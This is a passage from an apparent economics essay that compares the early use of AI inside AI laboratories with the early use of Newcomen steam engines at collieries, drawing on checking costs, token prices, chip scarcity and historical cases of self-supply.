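which is less than *h* only if c < qh. Take a four-hour task that the AI gets right half the time. A specialist who can check it in one hour saves an hour on average. Somebody who needs three hours to check it loses an hour, even if the AI is free. The slower checker gains only when the AI is right more than three times in four.

The ability to spot a model's mistakes quickly may explain the early use of AI in laboratories better than cheap compute does. If so, people who are slow to spot mistakes would wait for more reliable models, and cheaper ones wouldn't help them much. But good programmers everywhere have this ability, so it would explain why programmers took up AI early but not why laboratories were ahead of other software companies. Expert time is also expensive, unlike slack coal. Collieries didn't need experts to check the engine's work, since anyone could see whether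 it was raising water.

### Did outsiders wait for cheaper AI?

If the comparison held, most outsiders would wait for AI to become more efficient. Shipowners did wait for better engines. A steamship has to carry its own coal, so a longer voyage needs a more economical engine. The Roots of Progress' *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*, a review of Allen's book, gives his dates for when steam took over each route:

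| Route | Steam took over by |
|---|---|
| Britain to France and the Low Countries | 1855 |
| Britain to the eastern Mediterranean, 3,000 miles | 1865 |
| Across the Atlantic, 3,000 miles | Early 1870s |
| Britain to New Orleans, 5,000 miles | Late 1870s |
| Britain to Asia | 1880s |

AI customers did not wait like this. ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its launch. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each with Anthropic, up from about 950 the year before. They paid nearly seven times the cost of the compute, on average, and still wanted more than Anthropic could supply.

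Prices have still been falling. According to an index cited by ITPro, the average price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, fell from over $2 in June to 99 cents on 5 September. Anthropic said in September that a task cost about 40 per cent less with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5. Part of the improvement comes from hardware. Over a year, chips' capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while their raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could run about 1.8 times as much agent work.

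A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because a model may use more tokens to do it. The index may also have fallen partly because buyers switched to smaller models. It is hard to tell how much the lower prices increased use, since a shortage of compute was limiting sales. The caps at Uber and Accenture are the best sign that price matters to outsiders, but both companies were already using AI heavily, so price limited how much they used without stopping them from starting.

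### Does a shortage of chips lead to efficiency?

Cornish mine owners paid the most for coal and did the most to save it, so we might expect developers with few chips to make the most efficient models. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax have much less compute than OpenAI. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, became the best-known example when it published a strikingly low cost for training a model, but that figure covered only the final training run. Epoch AI found that final runs were a small part of research compute at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, so the cost of one run is a poor guide to the full cost of developing a model.

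Following also takes fewer resources than leading. In June, models that anyone could download were about four months behind the best private ones. A developer that far behind can learn from what the leaders have published or released, and avoid experiments that failed. It may then reach the same standard with less compute without having discovered a more efficient method. To tell whether its method was more efficient, we would have to compare the compute each developer used and allow for what the follower learned from others.

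Laboratories with a great deal of compute also try hard to save it. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and in August it published the first results for Jalapeño, a chip it had designed for running models. Richard Ho, the company's head of hardware, explained why in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* (2026), saying, "It was efficiency." He expects OpenAI to need all the chips itself for a long time. Unlike a colliery with small coal it could not sell, OpenAI can use or sell any compute it saves.

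Having few chips may even make it harder for laboratories to find ways to use less compute, because they discover better methods by running experiments, which need compute. Cornish mines, too, got their first much better engines from outsiders.

### Is self-supply a general pattern?

Collieries were also early users of steam locomotives. The first locomotives to do regular commercial work hauled coal at Middleton, near Leeds, from 1812, and others followed within a few years at Wylam and Killingworth in the north-east. As with pumping, collieries had both cheap fuel and an unusual need for the machine, because they had heavy loads to move. They also had wooden or iron rails already laid.

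Computer chips are another case, because engineers use computers to design the chips that go into computers. A reader commenting on Crawford's newsletter recalled that Intel's founders drew their first chip layouts by hand on transparent sheets, and that computers took over more of the work over the following decades. This was probably because chips became too complicated to draw by hand, which has little to do with the price of computing.

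OpenAI's Jalapeño may be the closest counterpart in AI to a colliery engine. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* claims that the company used AI to help design it. If so, a model helped produce the compute on which later models will run, much as a colliery's engine helped raise the coal that the engine burned. By contrast, a model that writes training code improves its successor, which is more like using an engine to build a better engine.

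Other machines first spread outside the energy industry. The spinning jenny saved labour, so it spread where labour was expensive. Allen calculates that buying one returned 38 per cent a year in England, 2.5 per cent in France and −5.2 per cent in India. There was hardly an electricity industry before electric light, so electric light did not start with a supplier of cheap electricity. When Thomas Edison opened his station in New York in 1882, his customers were mostly offices and shops.

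Input prices can matter a great deal even when users don't produce the input themselves. In the 1780s, a French ironworks at Le Creusot tried smelting with coke, which is made from coal. It had good equipment and expert advisers from England, but coal cost three-quarters more in France than in England, while charcoal cost less than half as much, and the attempt failed. New owners succeeded in the 1830s, when charcoal was more expensive and furnaces were better. This supports the idea that people adopt a machine or process where its inputs are cheap compared with the alternatives, but it gives no reason to expect the input's supplier to adopt it first.

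### Choosing cases that fit

Examples of self-supply are easy to find if we look only for them. Suppose there were fifty important inventions, and for ten of them the first big user was the industry that supplied the main input. A writer who cited five of those ten would seem to have found a rule, though the pattern held for only a fifth of the inventions.

We could make the same mistake in choosing the main input. Newcomen engines needed iron as well as coal, and if we count iron as the main input, they become a counterexample, because the Coalbrookdale ironworks bought its engine late. For AI, if we count data as the main input, the internet companies correspond to the collieries, as Lawrence said. If we count compute, the owners of data centres do. A laboratory clearly supplies its own main input only if we count skilled researchers as that input.

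A fairer test would set its rules before looking at who bought the machines. A historian could take every machine in a standard history of technology, define its main input as its largest running cost, and then look up who bought the first hundred. The test should also include industries that had a cheap input but did not use the machine. Steam engines can burn wood, and owners of remote forests often had timber that was not worth carrying to market. This timber was very much like the slack at coal mines, but few of the owners had a flooded mine to drain.
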